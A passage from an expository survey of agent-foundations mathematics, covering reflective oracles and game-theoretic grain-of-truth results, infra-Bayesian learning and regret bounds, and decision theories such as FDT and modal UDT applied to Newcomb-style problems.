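2. For each pair of tables, collect the pairs that correct it by one step. The new entry for the query (M, p) must be 1 if M's old value is above p and 0 if it is below p. If M's old value is exactly p, the new entry can be anything from 0 to 1.
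3. Find the new value of each program from its first step. If the program halts at once, the value is its output. If it flips a coin, the value is the average of the old values of the two programs that it could continue as. If it queries the oracle, the average is weighted by the old probability of a yes.
4. Each collection is non-empty and convex, and the corrections behave well under limits. Numbers above p can approach p itself, and this causes no trouble because every entry is allowed there.
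5. By Kakutani's theorem, some pair of tables belongs to its own collection. Its first table describes a reflective oracle.

The proof also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle can split the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in any way, so it can treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

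### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues fixed one reflective oracle and considered all the strategies that a program can compute with its help. This set includes every computable strategy, and because it is countable, a prior can give each member positive probability. One such prior comes from Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It gives a weight to every program that might have produced the data, and halves that weight for each extra bit of the program's length. AIXI uses this kind of prediction to choose actions.

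Ordinary Solomonoff induction is not computable, largely because some programs never halt. The oracle fills in the probabilities those programs leave missing. A program with access to the oracle can therefore predict at least as well as the weighted mixture of all such programs, up to a constant factor, and can find the best response to those predictions with one more query. That best response is also a program with oracle access, so a Bayesian player can face equally powerful Bayesian players and still have a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives their actual strategies positive probability.

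Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the set because the set lacks the third property on his list. If all the programs are numbered, a strategy can query the oracle in round n to find which of two moves program n favors, then make the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the set is program n for some n, so in round n it makes a move that the first strategy has probability zero of making.

Foster and Young's theorem allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Games with computable payoffs are among them because there are only countably many such games. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can create the exact ties that matching pennies requires. How the oracle completes programs that never halt affects the players' forecasts, which gives it enough freedom to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

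The 2016 paper left the proofs of its multi-player results to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, judged that the paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. The results now depend on what the players know:

| What the players know | How they choose | What happens in a computable game |
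|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best response | A Nash equilibrium exists that the players can compute with the oracle |
| A repeated game, but not each other's strategies | Best response to a broad prior | Play approaches that of an approximate equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the other players | Best response to a prior | Play may never approach an equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor the other players | Thompson sampling | The probability that each player is playing an approximately best response approaches 1 |

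The second row is surprising because a Bayesian player never has a reason to prefer randomising, yet in repeated matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

The failure in the third row comes from priors that discourage experiment. Leike and colleagues describe two players who do not know that they are playing matching pennies. Row repeats heads, heads, tails, and Column always plays heads, so Column wins only a third of the rounds. Column could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. But each player's prior gives high probability to a world in which any departure from the current routine leads to zero reward forever, so neither player tests this belief or corrects it.

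Thompson sampling makes players experiment. From time to time, a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This works in any computable game, even if the players do not initially know that other players exist. However, the theorem compares a player only with the best that is still possible given the player's history. If an experiment leads to a state in which every action earns nothing forever, the player counts as optimal from then on, so the guarantee is weak where mistakes are irreversible.

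### What "limit computable" concedes

No reflective oracle is computable, but Leike and colleagues showed that one of them is limit computable. Their algorithm searches through partial oracles, which at stage k cover the first k queries and give each a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. A computer can check in finite time whether a partial oracle follows the rules for a reflective oracle when every program runs for only k steps. The search extends a partial oracle if it can and backtracks if it can't. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the search eventually settles on one for each stage, and these partial oracles converge to a reflective oracle.

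The equilibrium strategies in the table, and the ones that use Thompson sampling, are therefore limit computable, whereas optimal strategies for the environments usually studied with AIXI are not. Still, a program can use only the search's current guess, with no measure of how good that guess is. Stage 10 alone has about 10³⁰ possible partial oracles, although the search need not visit them all.

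Mercier and colleagues' objection to limit-computable probabilities also applies here, arguably more strongly than to logical inductors, because there are theorems about a logical inductor's daily prices. Leike and colleagues suggest that approximating the oracle could lead to practical methods, but they prove nothing about players who use an early guess at it. Two players who stopped the search at different stages might also be using different guesses.

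### Who chooses the equilibrium

In many games, the choice of oracle also determines which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose two drivers each choose left or right, and both get a point if they choose the same side. Each asks the oracle whether the other chooses left with probability greater than 1/2. The rules allow an oracle to answer yes to both questions, answer no to both, or flip a coin for each. These three oracles give the game's three equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of every such game corresponds to some reflective oracle. A critic can fairly say that in a game played once, assuming a particular oracle means assuming the equilibrium.

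In partial defence, classical game theory makes a similar assumption less openly when it supposes, without explanation, that the players' expectations agree. The objection is also weaker for repeated games, because the convergence theorem holds for any reflective oracle, the players start out ignorant of each other's strategies, and the equilibrium they approach depends on their priors and experience as well as on the oracle. But the players must still all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real players, though they speculate that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something like an oracle.

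The theorems show that Bayesian players with very broad priors can, without contradiction, all be right about one another if they have a reflective oracle. Earlier impossibility results had suggested that they could not. No real agent has such an oracle, so the theorems do not predict how people or AI systems will play. Shorter versions of both main papers passed refereeing, the one on reflective oracles at a workshop on logic and rationality in 2015 and the one on the grain of truth at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016.

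### Agents that also predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, applied these ideas to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Most of the team works at Google. Hutter co-wrote both this paper and the one with Wyeth, but none of the others wrote the earlier papers on reflective oracles.

Such an agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself, so what it learns about itself can be evidence about others. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent expects that if it cooperates, the copy will too, so it cooperates. A program for a universe with two copies of one agent can be shorter than a program for a universe with two unrelated agents, because it has to describe the agent only once. A prior that favors short programs therefore favors universes in which agents resemble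 each other, so the resemblance does not have to be an extra assumption.

To ensure that these agents have a grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor's oracle answers whether a single predictor, given the history so far, assigns the next bit a probability greater than p. The predictor is a weighted mixture of all programs of a certain kind that can query this same oracle. Proving that such an oracle exists again requires a fixed-point argument.

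The new device is closer than a reflective oracle to both Solomonoff induction and machine learning. Programs that never halt contribute nothing to its forecasts, whereas a reflective oracle fills in their missing probabilities arbitrarily, and machine learning systems also train one predictive model and consult it. But all the agents must have the same prior, and each program can make only a limited number of queries per output bit, so the agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. It is not known whether a given prior determines a unique inductor, so the selection problem remains, and the agents have to share even more than before.

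Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth approach a state in which each acts optimally given its beliefs and experiences nothing that contradicts them. This guarantee can be weak, because they also show that, for ordinary Bayesian agents, any combination of deterministic strategies can be stable in this sense if the priors are bad enough. The agents would have to explore, as in matching pennies with unknown rules, but they leave the question of how self-predicting agents should explore to future work.

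### One predictor and a partial rule

If there is only one agent, nobody else needs to share its oracle. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies whether a predictor in this case can learn a rule that covers only part of what it sees. Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar mentored the work as a fellowship project.

Suppose every even bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. A good predictor should learn to predict the even bits. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to do so. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose odd bits that repeatedly make it uncertain about even bits it should predict confidently. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this when a rule determines the bits to be predicted, but they left open whether it also works when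 a rule gives only the probabilities of those bits.

With a reflective oracle, the predictor can learn both kinds of rule. Kusum's theorem covers any computable rule that sets lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is 1. The limits can be equal, or they can be 0 and 1 where the rule doesn't constrain the probability. If the true process stays within the limits, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability one, even if the process is otherwise uncomputable.

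The proof compares the predictor with a corrected version of itself, which copies each forecast that lies within the limits and moves any other to the nearest limit. A program with access to the oracle can do this, so the corrected version is one of the predictor's hypotheses and has positive weight. Like the player whose prior contained a grain of 1/1000, the predictor can do worse than this hypothesis only by a bounded factor over the whole sequence. The argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its forecasts are too hard to compute for the corrected version to be among its hypotheses.

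The theorem also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose a description of the rule, plus a constant that depends on the predictor, takes B bits. Then the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than ε is at most B ln 2/(2ε²). For B = 100 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 3,500 forecasts. A logical inductor has no comparable guarantee for theorems. But the bound does not show when the mistakes will happen, and the forecasts still require the oracle.

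A rule of this kind is compatible with many probability distributions and does not determine which is more likely. Infra-Bayesianism uses such sets of distributions as hypotheses, both to predict and to choose actions.

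## Learning when no hypothesis is fully correct

Most guarantees in learning theory assume realizability, meaning the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth is one form of this assumption. When realizability fails, more data can make a Bayesian learner confident of something false.

Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 10% of the time or 60% of the time, and the real figure is 35%. In the long run, the odds in favour of 60% grow by a factor of about 1.1 per flip, so after a few thousand flips the learner is practically certain that the figure is 60%. If somebody then offers an even one-dollar bet on heads before each flip, the learner keeps accepting and loses 30 cents a flip on average.

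Adding 35% to the list would solve this case, but an agent cannot list every candidate for the world it lives in. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, points out that a forecaster always needs more computation than any of its hypotheses. Realizability therefore requires an environment simpler than the agent, but a real agent's environment contains the agent itself and perhaps others like it. Giving the agent a reflective oracle removes this difficulty, but no computer can implement one.

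Vanessa Kosoy proposes instead using hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. In 2020, Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice that develops this idea. The theory is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. *Agent Foundations*, a page from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes the agenda as an attempt at a mathematical theory of rational agents with limited computation.

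### Hypotheses with gaps

Kosoy (2017) calls such a hypothesis an incomplete model. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions over sequences of observations that is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. One example is the set of all distributions under which the next observation is an odd number. Another describes a sensor that has three possible readings and gives one of them at random 30% of the time, so each reading has a probability of at least 0.1 whatever the sensor is measuring.

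Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that the true process satisfies. The process can otherwise be arbitrarily complex and can even react to the forecasts.

The proof adapts the market from logical induction. Each model has gamblers who profit if the model is true and the forecasts keep violating it. The market limits their profits, so the forecasts cannot keep violating a true model. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. Kusum's later result for partial rules bounds the number of mistakes, but requires a reflective oracle.

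### Choosing by the worst case

To choose between actions, an agent that uses a set of distributions needs a single value for each action. An infra-Bayesian agent uses the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives for that action, and picks the action for which this minimum is highest.

Suppose option A gives an average reward of 0.5, and the agent knows only that option B's average reward lies between 0.4 and 0.7. B guarantees an average of only 0.4, so the agent chooses A. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over B's range would value it at 0.55 and choose B.

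This rule is much older than infra-Bayesianism. In the field of imprecise probability, which Isaac Levi and Peter Walley helped to establish, a closed convex set of distributions is called a credal set, and Walley's theory of lower previsions deals with minimum expectations over such sets. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule, under the name maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preference. They required independence only for mixtures with a sure outcome, and added an axiom that an agent indifferent between two options values any mixture of them at least as highly as either one.

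In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) motivates the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on red and a bet on black equally within each urn, but value both bets less for the unknown urn. No single prior explains this, because the probabilities of red and black add to 1 in either urn. But if the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet on either colour that pays 100 dollars has a worst-case expected value of 40 dollars, compared with 50 for the known urn.

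The paradox is evidence about how people choose, but it does not establish how they should choose. In this example, the agent can even remove its disadvantage by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, because its expected payoff is then 50 dollars whatever the urn contains.

### When the learner can experiment

If the agent faces A and B repeatedly, the best approach depends on what is uncertain about B.

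Suppose B's average is fixed but unknown. The learner can treat each possible average as a separate hypothesis and find out which is right. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner can estimate B's average to within about 0.05 by trying it 400 times, and would lose at most 40 points compared with choosing A. If B's average were 0.7, a learner that never tried it would lose 2,000 points over 10,000 rounds.

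Now suppose B's average can move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7 from one round to the next. Even after four hundred good rounds, it could be 0.4 in the next one. This uncertainty belongs inside a single hypothesis. A learner who always chooses A earns as much as anyone could guarantee.

A learner can also combine the two kinds of uncertainty. It might add the hypothesis that B's average payout varies but never falls below 0.6. It can then choose B, and go back to A if the payouts fall further below 0.6 than chance would explain. If the hypothesis is true, the learner earns at least about 0.6 a round. If it is false, the learner loses little before finding out, since B is still better than A while its payouts stay near 0.6.

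This learner is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy's 2024 algorithm works the same way, acting on the most favourable hypothesis that the data still allow. Such optimism is a standard method for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards.

### Updating without abandoning a good plan

Updating a set of distributions is harder than it looks. It seems natural to apply Bayes's rule to each distribution separately, but an agent that does this may no longer want to follow its own best plan. Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, gives an example (Diffractor is Appel's pen name). An agent sees the toss of a fair coin and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, and has no probabilities for which:

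- In COPY, it earns 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so only the response to heads is in doubt:

| Plan | Average in COPY | Average in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
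|---|---|---|---|
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. This had probability 1/2 in both environments, so updating each one separately rules out neither. Either word now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The worst case is therefore 0 whichever word the agent says, and it no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

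The infra-Bayesian update keeps two extra numbers for each distribution, a scale λ and an offset b, and values an action at λ × (expected reward) + b. The scale is the probability that the distribution gave to the observation. The offset is the part of the expected reward that comes from the possibilities the observation ruled out. Here λ is 0.5 in both environments. If the coin had landed tails, the agent would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the offsets are half of these, 0.5 and 0.25.

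With the offsets, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. These values match the table, so the agent still says "tails". If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every action, so it doesn't affect the choice and the rule reduces to Bayes's.

The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's updated beliefs are no longer separate from its goals and plans, because the offset depends on its rewards and on what it would have done if the coin had landed tails. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described the basic idea in 1993, with an update that evaluates each option together with a fixed plan for the cases that did not occur. Infra-Bayesianism turns that update into a general calculus and, more importantly, combines it with a theory of how fast an agent can learn which set is correct.

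### How fast an agent can learn

Learning theorists measure performance by regret, the gap between a learner's total reward and a benchmark. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average gap per round shrinks to zero. The infra-Bayesian benchmark is the highest reward the learner could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. In the example with A and B, this is 0.5 a round if B can vary freely, and 0.6 a round if B never falls below 0.6.

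Standard bandit theory has two models. In a stochastic bandit, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial bandit, rewards can change arbitrarily, and the benchmark is the best single arm in hindsight. This benchmark is more demanding, but useful guarantees require either a limited number of arms or rewards that depend on the arm in a regular way. Kosoy instead requires regularity only in the set of possible outcomes.

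One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how they split these trips between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. The learner can estimate this average and plan for the worst split. When linear equations define the sets, as here, and the hypotheses lie in a finite-dimensional space, Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order √N after N rounds, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many arms. If a suitable gap separates the hypotheses, regret grows only like log N.

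Hypotheses that are inequalities are harder to learn, although a simple one, such as that B never falls below 0.6, causes no difficulty with two arms. Kosoy constructed a family of problems in D dimensions that come arbitrarily close to pure inequalities, and for which every learner has regret of order at least N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With 21 dimensions that is N^0.9, which is hardly better than not learning.

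*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), peer-reviewed at the Conference on Learning Theory, develops a more general theory. Each hypothesis assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to every action, and in each round the environment may use any distribution in the set, even one that depends on all earlier rounds. The paper adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward a learner can lose while its observations fail to tell the hypotheses apart. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough as observations become more informative, and the learner can estimate well enough, regret over T rounds grows like T raised to a power less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no learner can achieve that rate.

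The estimates come from another prediction market, in which each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts contradict it. Each round can add at most 1 to the total error relative to the true hypothesis. With a thousand hypotheses, that total stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still mislead the learner. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, the arm actually gives 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but could lead the learner to choose this arm over a better one. Appel and Kosoy therefore added a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

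They applied the theory to two problems that already had regret bounds, the linear bandits of Kosoy's 2024 work and a form of reinforcement learning that others had studied. In the table, Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses. In the second problem, the learner acts in T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. The bounds leave out logarithms, and those for linear bandits also leave out factors they share.

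| Problem | Earlier bound on regret | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| Robust linear bandits | Z²√T | Z√T |
| Robust reinforcement learning in episodes | H²(SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | H√(S³AT) |

The improvement in the second row appears only after many episodes. One factor of H in the earlier bound comes from a different limit on rewards. If we remove that factor and ignore constants, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. The new algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T is an open question.

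A more important limitation for safety is that the sets of possible outcomes stay the same in every round, whatever the learner did before. A bad choice can reduce the reward in one episode but cannot make things permanently worse. The theorems therefore do not cover irreversible mistakes, where worst-case reasoning might seem most useful.

### Objections and the state of the work

One objection is that the theory is too cautious. An agent that knows only that a coin lands heads between 10% and 60% of the time turns down an even bet on heads, which avoids the Bayesian learner's losses. But it also turns down an even $1 bet on tails, which would earn it an average of 30 cents a flip if the true chance of heads is 35%.

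Defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. It can also consider the hypothesis that heads comes up less than 45% of the time, and it bets on tails once the flips support this. Appel and Kosoy note that when several hypotheses are true, a learner with low regret does at least about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. The reply is convincing for repeated decisions with suitable hypotheses, but it does not help with a single decision, where the agent would still prefer A's 0.5 to an option whose average could be anything from 0.49 to 0.99.

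The theory is also hard to learn. In *Infrabayesianism*, a post on a forum for category theorists, Rogers (2022) wrote that only a few people could follow some of the mathematical frameworks in AI safety, and shared an advertisement for someone to write teaching material on infra-Bayesianism. Diffractor now recommends that newcomers read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of the 2020 introduction, whose notation is obsolete. Gelb's text goes beyond ordinary credal sets only in its last part.

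Others have developed similar mathematics for different purposes. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues presented *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The paper uses credal sets to study models whose data change between training and deployment. This supports the choice of credal sets as a tool, though not the rest of Kosoy's agenda.

The theory is still far removed from trained AI systems. Kosoy expects real systems to approximate an infra-Bayesian agent at best, as they would a Bayesian one, but hopes the ideal will still help explain them. Soares defended the study of proof-based agents in a similar way. In both cases, a trained system might not approximate the ideal.

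The first working implementation came only in May 2026, in Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues' *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds. It stores only the corners of each set, which keeps the calculations manageable because the update never creates new corners. In a test environment with the kind of uncertainty the theory is designed for, the agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learners. It also chose the more profitable option in Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on a prediction of the agent's own choice.

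## Choices that others predict

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and can take both or only the second. The first is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars. The second is opaque and holds either a million dollars or nothing. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who gets 99% of such choices right puts the million in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to take both.

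The two leading theories of rational choice both maximise expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory uses P(o|a), the probability of outcome o given that the agent takes action a. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so if we measure utility in dollars, the options have these values:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

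The evidential agent therefore takes one box, and it would do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. It weighs each outcome o by P(o|do(a)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To calculate this probability, one sets the action to a, recomputes everything the action causes, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the action cannot affect its contents. If the box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000p dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. The causal agent therefore takes both boxes whatever p is, and usually leaves with 1,000 dollars.

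Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that evidential theory goes wrong in other cases. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which rejects both theories, gives one such case. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her a million dollars. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars in only two cases: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is a sign that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays, even though paying has no effect on termites. People who would pay get the letter only when their houses are sound, so their willingness to pay costs them money without preventing termites.

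### Choosing an output instead of an action

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third theory, FDT. An FDT agent considers which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting the effects everywhere the procedure runs or someone predicts its output. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a good prediction of an agent's choice depends on what the agent's procedure outputs, even if the prediction was made years earlier.

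Functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on a model of the world, as causal decision theory does, but it sets the output of the decision procedure instead of the physical action. It uses probabilities of the form P(o|do(output = a)). In Newcomb's problem, the prediction changes with the output, so the expected values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and an FDT agent takes one box. Whether the house has termites does not depend on the agent's decision procedure, so an FDT agent that receives the letter refuses to pay.

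FDT thus agrees with evidential theory about the boxes and with causal theory about the letter. It disagrees with both in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and death would be as bad as losing a million dollars. A driver will give the hitchhiker a lift to the city only after predicting that the hitchhiker will pay 1,000 dollars on arrival, and the driver's predictions are correct 99% of the time.

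A causal agent that has reached the city gains nothing by paying, so it keeps the money. An evidential agent also keeps it, because it already knows that it is safe and paying would only indicate a loss of 1,000 dollars. The driver can usually foresee this, and so usually leaves either agent behind. On average, an agent that would refuse to pay loses 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, while one that would pay loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars.

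The FDT agent pays. It uses the fact that it is in the city to identify which output to vary, which is its response to being in the city. The driver's forecast depends on that output, so the agent does not hold the rescue fixed when varying it.

Wei Dai had proposed a similar theory, updateless decision theory, on the forum Less Wrong in 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the two ideas behind it. The agent chooses a policy, which is a response to every possible observation, before it updates on what it observes. It evaluates each policy by supposing that its algorithm outputs that policy, including all the consequences for copies of the agent and predictions of its choices. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also chooses policies, so the two theories are largely the same.

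Soares and Fallenstein show that letting a causal agent improve its own decision rule only partly fixes the rule. Suppose somebody is going to copy a causal agent and have it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. The agent would rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying, because the rewrite would cause both programs to cooperate and earn it 2 points instead of 1. It would turn down the same rewrite after the copying, because it could no longer affect the other program. A self-repaired agent would therefore resist a blackmailer who studied it after the repair, but not one who had obtained its original source code.

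Causal theorists have a strong argument for taking both boxes, because doing so pays more whatever the predictor did. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case where the same reasoning leads to a worse result. Death, a perfect predictor, has already decided where to look for Carl tomorrow. In Damascus or Aleppo, Carl gets 0 if Death finds him and 1,000 if not. On Mount Olympus, he gets 500 if Death finds him, because he can then talk with the gods, and −1 if not. Wherever Death has gone, both cities are worth more than Olympus, so causal theory never recommends going there. For example, if Death is in Aleppo, Carl gets 0 there, 1,000 in Damascus and −1 on Olympus. But a perfect predictor finds him everywhere, so a causal agent gets 0, while evidential and FDT agents go to Olympus and get 500.

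In an older version of the story, Carl's only choices are to stay in Damascus or pay to flee to Aleppo. Causal theory's recommendation is unstable, because the more certain Carl is of either choice, the better the other looks. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023), which states evidential theory in terms of category theory, works through this version and concludes that he should stay and save the fare.

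### The forgetful driver

Game theorists treat a strategy as a complete plan. For a player with perfect memory, a plan that is best at the start remains best at every later step. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) showed that this can fail for a player who forgets.

A driver has to leave a highway at the second of two identical exits and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. The first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p² on average. Always continuing gives 1, but the best plan is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3.

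Now he reaches an exit. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he recalculates with this probability, still using one value of p for both exits, the best p is 1/3. He therefore wants to abandon the best plan, although nothing unexpected has happened. The only plan he would never want to revise is p = 4/9, and its expected payoff is only 32/27, or about 1.19.

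The conflict disappears if the driver varies only his present choice and assumes that he will follow the plan at any other exit. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that optimal plans always pass this test, but they did not adopt this approach as the resolution. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there was no paradox, because planning and acting involve different considerations.

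Piccione and Rubinstein call committing to the best initial plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", and updateless theory prescribes the same rule. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that the driver's two choices match because of his poor memory, which gives the problem the structure of Newcomb's problem without a predictor.

The description of the driver's game specifies the outcome of every plan and which decisions must be the same, so the driver never has to ask what would happen if a fixed program gave a different output. One could describe Newcomb's problem the same way, by treating the predictor's simulation as another point at which the agent chooses. The harder mathematical problem is to derive such a description from the source code of a world that contains the agent.

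### A proof that five dollars is better than ten

The five-and-ten problem is a small example. A world program U pays the agent program A 5 dollars for taking a five-dollar bill and 10 dollars for taking a ten-dollar bill. *5-and-10* describes the difficulty informally. An agent that knows it always takes the larger amount could reason that, if it took the five, the five would have to be worth more than the ten.

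Demski and Garrabrant make this precise with an agent A that knows its own code and the code of the world, U. The agent searches for proofs in PA of sentences of the form "if A takes the five, U pays x, and if A takes the ten, U pays y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if A takes the five, U pays 5, and if A takes the ten, U pays 0".

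1. Suppose PA proves P. Then A finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it takes the five.
2. U then pays 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because in logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

PA has proved a true statement. The second half of P is true because the agent never takes the ten, but it is useless as advice. Researchers call such an implication a spurious counterfactual. Proving it makes it true, just as proving that two FairBots cooperate makes them cooperate.

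Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that avoids the trap by going through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks for an action that provably leads there, and it takes the first such action it finds. With the two bills, it first considers getting 10 dollars, proves that taking the ten-dollar bill leads to that outcome, and takes it.

A spurious proof cannot mislead this agent. When it acts on a proof of "if I do a, I get o", it does a, and since PA proves only truths, it gets o. It has already checked that no action provably leads to anything better. That check requires a device that can determine when no proof exists, so this is a definition of a good choice, not a practical algorithm.

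### What the modal version proves

Modal UDT is a version of this agent in provability logic, where one can calculate its choices in stages, as for FairBot and PrudentBot. A decision problem is provably fair if one can prove that the outcome depends only on the agent's action and not on how the agent chose it. The main theorem about modal UDT is that for every provably fair problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent could get.

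To prove this, let φ state what each action leads to. From φ, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. It might first find a proof about another action and take that action instead. Since φ is true, that action would lead to the outcome in the proof. The agent searches for the best outcome first, and no action leads to a better one, so the other action must be equally good.

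*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that the agent does not need an axiom that lists the answers for the specific problem, a device that may look like cheating. A sufficiently strong statement of consistency is enough, because it settles all the relevant formulas.

The theorem guarantees a strong enough system for each problem, but no single system works for all of them. For any version of the agent, one can design a fair problem that computes what that version would do and rewards only agents that do something else.

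The theorem also covers worlds that run the agent, but not all worlds that predict it by searching for a proof of what it will do. For one pair of simple problems of this second kind, no modal agent does as well as possible on both. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a version of the agent that moves to a stronger formal system whenever its proof search fails. In some worlds that predict this version, it does worse than a program that always takes the same action. The results are therefore weakest for problems like Newcomb's, which motivated the theory.

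### The missing definition

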